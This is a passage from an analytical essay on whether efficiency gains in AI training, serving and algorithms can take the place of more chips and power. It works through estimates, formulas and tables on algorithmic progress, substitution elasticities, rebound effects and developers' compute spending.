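The pretraining estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which compared 231 language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The figure in the last row is far lower because, in Gundlach's earlier experiments, most of the gain came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run.

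The first two figures are similar but measure different things, so neither confirms the other. Saving training compute doesn't reduce the cost of inference by the same factor. When developers balance model size against training data in the usual way, the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute. A method that needs 2.7 times less compute can therefore match the old result with a model about 1.6 times smaller, which makes inference about 1.6 times cheaper per token. The remaining factor of 2 in the 3.2× figure must come from other sources.

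Serving software, distillation, mixture-of-experts designs and shorter chains of reasoning could each supply much of that. Developers can also train a small model on far more data than the usual balance between model size and data suggests. Training then costs more but every later request costs less, which lowers the price of inference without any advance in algorithms.

Forecasts can depend on how much of the remainder is algorithmic and how long those algorithmic gains can continue. Tadepalli models whether AI systems could keep accelerating AI research with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. One of the two conditions for this is that the work AI systems get from each unit of inference compute grows at least as fast as research labour has been growing, about 2.4× a year. Tadepalli's central estimate, which pools all four measures in the table, is just above that threshold at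 2.5× a year. Uncertainty about this rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the model's outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

The inference remainder of 3.2× would pass the threshold by itself, but if serving software supplied 1.5× of it, the 2.1× left for models would fall below the threshold. Tadepalli is right to count serving gains, because they let the same chips run more AI researchers. But a provider can fill batches and raise utilisation only so far. Once those gains run out, a growth rate that includes them will fall unless models improve faster.

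## Can efficiency gains take the place of more chips and power?

Suppose that no more AI chips went into service after today and no data centre got a larger power connection. Developers could still get more useful work from the chips they have. To express that work as lost supply, take 2.5× a year, the recent growth rate of new capacity, as normal growth. A gain of g then replaces this much of it:

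**months replaced = 12 × ln(g) ÷ ln(2.5)**

By this formula, doubling the useful work from existing chips replaces about nine months of growth.

### What developers could gain under a freeze

The starting points in the table are typical of real systems, and the end points are ambitious guesses.

| Source of gain | Assumed improvement | Gain | Months replaced | Recurs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling and power losses | Peak PUE falls from 1.2 to 1.1 | 1.09× | 1.1 | No |
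| Recovery from failures | Goodput rises from 85% to 95% | 1.12× | 1.5 | No |
| Scheduling | Chips are busy 85% of the time instead of 60% | 1.42× | 4.6 | No |
| Training software | MFU rises from 40% to 60% | 1.5× | 5.3 | No |
| Number format in training | 8 bits replace 16 | 1.22× | 2.6 | Perhaps once more |
| Serving software | Chips reach 60% of their memory bandwidth instead of 30% | 2× | 9.1 | No |
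| Chips and racks | None without new hardware | 1× | 0 | Yes, with each replacement |

The lower PUE might achieve nothing, because it frees power but under a freeze there are no new chips to use it. It helps only at sites that slow their chips down for lack of power.

For training, the gains from recovery, scheduling, MFU and number format multiply to 2.9× if they don't overlap, which replaces about 14 months of growth. For serving, better scheduling and better use of memory bandwidth multiply to 2.8×, also about 14 months. The table leaves out speculative decoding because, as Epoch AI notes, most large providers probably use it already. If total capacity would otherwise have kept growing at 3.3× a year, the rate Epoch AI has found since 2022, the 2.9× would replace less than 11 months of growth. Engineers would also need time to achieve it. If they took three years, useful training work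 would grow about 1.4× a year and then stop.

Better chips help only when owners replace old ones. Suppose owners replace a fifth of their chips each year, keep total power constant, and get 35% more work per watt from the new ones. Total output rises by 7% in the first year, which is less than a month of normal growth. Replacing a very old chip gains much more, but supply has grown so fast that most chips are recent.

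A freeze on spending would be much milder than a freeze on chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and that chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If buyers repeated their 2025 spending for three more years and retired no chips, the stock would grow 1.9×, 1.6× and then 1.5×, or about 4.5× in total. Growth of 2.5× a year would multiply it almost 16× over the same period.

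An individual company could also increase its compute during a freeze by renting chips from others. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could in principle quadruple their compute without any new chips, though this would leave less for everyone else.

The remaining source of efficiency gains is better algorithms. Tadepalli's pooled estimate of efficiency progress on a fixed task is 2.5× a year, which happens to equal the growth rate of new capacity. If that progress continued without new chips, it could make up for all the lost growth in capacity.

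### The case for substitution

Lu offers the clearest mathematical argument that efficiency can keep AI progress going on a fixed budget. He assumes that developers use the same physical resources every year and that the work they get from each unit of resources doubles β times a year. They start with one year's worth of compute already accumulated. Adding up the compute from each later moment and putting the total into the scaling law gives the excess loss after t years, as a fraction of its starting value:

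**relative excess loss = (1 + (2^(βt) − 1) ÷ (β ln 2))^(−κ)**

The outer bracket is the accumulated compute, and κ is Lu's scaling exponent of 0.063. With 0.75 efficiency doublings a year, accumulated compute reaches 8.2 times its starting value after three years, and excess loss falls to 0.88. With no doublings, accumulated compute reaches only 4 times, and excess loss falls to 0.92. The two losses are close because κ is small, but reaching 0.88 without efficiency gains would take more than seven years.

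Lu's equation holds resources constant, whereas developers have been adding chips and power quickly. The same calculation works with growing resources.

| Over three years | Accumulated compute (start = 1) | Relative excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither grows | 4 | 0.92 |
| Efficiency doubles 0.75 times a year | 8.2 | 0.88 |
| Resources grow 2.5× a year | 17 | 0.84 |
| Both grow | 52 | 0.78 |

At Lu's rate, efficiency replaces only part of the growth in supply. To replace all of it, efficiency would have to double every nine months instead of every sixteen. The ranking doesn't depend on the exponent κ, although every gain reduces the loss more when κ is larger. With the Chinchilla law's value of about 0.15, three years of Lu's doublings cut the excess loss to 0.73, compared with 0.81 without them.

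The rate of 0.75 doublings a year comes from a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months until 2019. It therefore covers algorithms but not chips, kernels or serving. Lu also converts a 280-fold fall in the price of a fixed language-model score over two years into 4.1 doublings a year, and warns that the two rates aren't comparable. He acknowledges that AI has no single agreed rate of improvement and that different layers improve at different rates. Chips whose performance per watt rises by 35% a year supply about 0.43 doublings a year.

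*The Race to Efficiency* (Lu, 2025), an earlier version of the argument, defended constant power as an upper bound on progress because fluctuations in resources would slow it. As the table shows, this bound is wrong if resources grow. It can also fail when average power stays the same, since a developer that uses less power early and more later does more of its work after efficiency has improved. Lu tested the effect of changing the initial stock of compute. With two doublings a year, adding an extra year's worth to the baseline delayed one target from 5.06 years to 5.78. But this test doesn't cover resources that grow throughout the period.

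The assumption of smooth progress matters much less. If efficiency doubled in a single jump every 16 months instead of rising continuously, excess loss after three years would be 0.89 instead of 0.88. Whether the doublings continue matters more. The 2.9× gain available to training under a freeze would sustain Lu's rate for about two years. If efficiency then stopped improving, excess loss after ten years would be 0.81, compared with 0.69 if the doublings continued and 0.86 if there were none at all. The doublings are an input to Lu's equation, so it is not evidence that engineers can keep producing them on a fixed stock of chips.

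### Gains that grow with compute

The strongest evidence that efficiency gains can't take the place of more chips and power comes from training experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the largest algorithmic gains grow with the size of the training run. They trained Transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and older LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, and fitted a scaling law to each architecture. They then extrapolated the gap between the two to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute of a typical notable model in 2023.

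| Change in method | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352× | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× | Yes |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6× | No |
| Together | 3,360× | Mostly |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain from all these methods may be only about 20×. Doubling the number of transistors every two years, the pace of Moore's law, would bring 32× over a decade, so a developer at that small scale would have gained more from hardware than from algorithms.

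An annual rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the baseline and on how fast training compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers with the same mixture-of-experts design, trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, even though the design doesn't change, while their advantage over dense Transformers stays at 2×. Under a freeze, the advantage over LSTMs would stop growing once training runs stopped growing. Developers would keep the advantage they already had, because their runs would be as large as before.

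Some of the 2.5× annual efficiency gain that could have replaced new chips may therefore itself depend on them. The pretraining estimates in Tadepalli's pool cover years when training runs grew rapidly. His main estimate, based on inference prices, avoids comparing runs of different sizes, but it could still depend on growing training compute, because developers can improve a small model by training it for longer.

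The extrapolation covers a factor of more than a million in compute, so a small error in the LSTM's scaling exponent changes the total a great deal. Researchers have also spent far more effort learning to scale Transformers than LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. But when Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the gain. The experiments don't test new datasets, and the study ends in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major part of training. One change of architecture dominates the result, so this history is a poor guide to what the next large improvement will look like.

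Limits on compute can also stop researchers from recognising a good idea. Suppose a new method has no advantage at 10^19 FLOP, but its multiplier doubles with every thousandfold increase in compute. A team that tests it only at 10^19 FLOP will probably reject it, even though it would show a 2× gain at 10^22 and a 4× gain at 10^25.

How serious this is depends on the developer's size. A cluster of 10,000 chips that does 4 × 10^18 useful FLOP a second can run the smallest of these tests in 2.5 seconds, the middle one in about 42 minutes and the largest in 29 days. A frontier developer could therefore keep testing many ideas at moderate scale under a freeze, but each full-scale test would compete for compute with the training of its next model.

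### How well research effort replaces compute

Experiments already take up much of a developer's compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. More researchers, human or AI, could design better experiments and waste fewer of them. Whether this could make up for a lack of compute depends on how easily research labour can replace compute, which economists call the elasticity of substitution between the two.

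An elasticity of zero means research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, so extra researchers with no extra compute achieve nothing. If the elasticity is above one, enough of either input can make up for a shortage of the other. The table holds compute fixed and combines labour and compute using a standard formula that gives them equal weight at the start.

| Elasticity | Research output with 10× the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
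|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.61 | 2.1× | 3.0× |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | about 30× |
| 2 | 4.3× | No limit |

Researchers disagree widely about how easily one input can replace another. Tadepalli reports that Whitfill and Wu's estimates for AI research run from fixed proportions to easy substitution. Models of how AI affects economic growth usually assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 to 0.67, but they draw on economy-wide data on capital and labour, which may have little to do with an AI laboratory. Tadepalli uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. His model includes the compute that runs automated researchers but not the compute for their experiments. It can therefore be used to test whether AI labour could replace human labour on a fixed stock of chips, but not whether either could replace experiments.

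A related number is the return on research, which is how many times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. If AI systems do the research and the return is above one, each round of progress adds more than enough labour for the next, so progress can accelerate with a fixed stock of chips. If the return is below one, progress slows. Tadepalli compares his result with estimates by Ho and Whitfill, by Davidson and Houlden, and by Erdil and colleagues.

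| Estimate | Field | Return | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Pooled, mainly inference | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Only one of the five ranges lies entirely above one. Acceleration also requires AI systems to take over new research tasks fast enough that the tasks only people can do don't limit progress. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He cautions that this figure isn't a probability, because he chose the inputs to cover the published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the simulations.

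Tadepalli measures research input by the number of staff, which could make the estimated return too high. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3× a year, but Epoch AI estimates that the company's compute grew 17× in two years, or about 4.1× a year. If staff and compute each contributed half of research input, that input grew 3.1× a year, and Tadepalli's central return drops from 1.07 to 0.81. The equal split is arbitrary, but under any split, the data can't show what the same researchers would have discovered without more chips, because staff and compute grew together.

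### Would cheaper inference free chips for training?

A developer that serves its users with fewer chips could use the rest for research. The gain depends on how it divides its compute between the two. The next table uses Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at three companies. The last column shows how much R&D compute would rise if inference needed half as much compute, traffic stayed the same, and the company moved all the saved compute to R&D.

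| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Rise in R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 33% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 13% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 2% |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from their stock-market filings. The Anthropic figures are less certain because Epoch AI derived them from press reports of the company's projections near the end of the year. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, so the same improvement would have raised its R&D compute by about 50%.

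Anthropic's filing points to a smaller gain. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and less than a third of that went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). If Anthropic had halved the compute needed for serving and moved the savings to its other work, compute for that work would have risen by less than 25%. For all these companies, making experiments and training more efficient would help research at least as much as the same improvement in serving.

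The calculation also assumes that traffic doesn't grow. If traffic grows tenfold a year, it uses up a doubling in serving efficiency in 3.6 months. A developer may also not want to move the chips, because serving customers pays well. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16 billion, based on the quarterly figures and growth rates in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is more than $5 on average for each dollar of compute used to serve customers. An additional chip would probably earn less than the average, but if customers are waiting, a company has a strong reason to use spare chips for them.

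### Rebound

When something becomes cheaper to produce, people tend to use more of it. If use grows faster than efficiency, total consumption of the resources needed to produce it rises. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's consumption of coal. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) applies the term to AI, where the cost of compute is falling but total spending keeps rising.

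Whether total use rises depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose serving efficiency doubles and the price of a task halves. If customers then buy 1.4 times as many tasks, the provider needs 30% fewer chips. If they buy twice as many, it needs the same number, and if they buy 2.8 times as many, it needs 40% more.

Judging by token counts, AI use is growing much faster than the hardware that serves it. Epoch AI found that Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, about 10 times as many as a year earlier. The research group Exponential View estimates that all providers together process about 5 billion a second, also growing about 10× a year. Inference capacity for a fixed model is growing only 3.4× a year, so tokens per unit of capacity would have to rise 2.9× a year to keep up, through smaller models, better software or shorter contexts.

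Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens software engineers might use. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or roughly 1 million output tokens each per day if inputs are 25 times as long as outputs. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. About 14 million engineers used AI daily in 2025. If all of them used it as heavily as the employees at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could supply 20 billion a second with short inputs, but only 500 million with 128,000-token inputs. Demand could therefore exceed supply if inputs are long.

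Recorded traffic was still far below capacity. With inputs of 8,000 tokens and outputs of 1,000, those Blackwell chips could process about 180 billion tokens a second in total, 36 times Exponential View's figure, which probably counts both inputs and outputs. At the growth rates above, demand would take more than three years to close that gap. With 128,000-token inputs, the gap is 13-fold and would close in a little over two years. If the average model needed five times as much computing as Kimi K2.6, both periods would be about 18 months shorter. Those chips also have to train models, so a shortage could come sooner.

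Tokens are a weak measure of demand for compute, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the new tokens come from small models, or how much longer requests have become. API prices have also fallen over the period, and better small models both attract new uses and replace larger models. Prefix reuse also distorts the count, because one agent turn can add 100,000 tokens even if the server reads 95% of them from a cache. Token counts could therefore grow 10× while the computing needed grows much more slowly.

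Rental prices are better evidence of a shortage, because they reflect supply as well as demand. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% that year. New chips were making each operation cheaper, so without strong demand the rental price of older chips should have fallen. Anthropic also reduced its users' quotas at peak hours.

None of this shows that efficiency caused the growth in demand. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced it by about $600 million. At the old prices, revenue would have been roughly $17.6 billion, so customers bought about 52% more while average prices fell by only about 3%. Price cuts that small can't explain much of the increase, so better models and new customers must account for most of it.

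But token prices don't reflect the savings when a new model needs fewer tokens for a task or finishes one that its predecessor couldn't. These savings probably explain some of the 52%. To measure rebound properly, researchers would need to know how many tasks customers would have bought if efficiency had stayed the same, and no public data show that.

### Why efficient companies keep buying hardware

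Efficiency is a substitute for chips as an input to production. If software raises output per chip by 25%, a company can do the same work with 20% fewer chips or 25% more work with the same number. Its choice depends on how much the additional work is worth.

Suppose a chip costs $2.50 an hour to own and run and produces tokens worth $4. New software then doubles its output. If competition cuts the price of tokens by 30%, the chip earns $5.60 an hour, so its hourly profit rises from $1.50 to $3.10 and the company has more reason to buy another. If the price halves, the chip earns $4 as before. The efficiency gain makes an extra chip less profitable only if the price falls by more than half, which could happen if demand hardly grew.

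So far, companies have mostly chosen to do more work. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% the quarter before. The increase doesn't mean that Anthropic's systems became less efficient. About half the spending was on short-term contracts, which the company says cost significantly more than comparable long-term ones, and revenue can lag behind research spending by months or years.

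Over a longer period, spending has risen along with efficiency. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it for compute and infrastructure. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Axios puts the 2026 total at nearly $700 billion, though some pays for data-centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems.

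These figures show only that efficiency gains were smaller than the growth in the work companies wanted to do. They don't show that efficiency failed as a substitute, because without it companies would have needed more hardware for the same work or would have done less.

Buying more hardware may become harder. If leading developers keep growing faster than the industry, Epoch AI expects that within a few years they will run out of compute to take over from other companies. To keep growing 4× a year after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending annually, from about $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

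If capital spending grew by 20% a year instead, and chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, new capacity would grow about 1.6× a year. Efficiency would have to improve by another 1.6× a year for the useful work done by new capacity to keep growing at 2.5× a year. The 2.9× available from better training systems would be enough for a little over two years. After that, the difference would have to come from faster progress in chips or algorithms.
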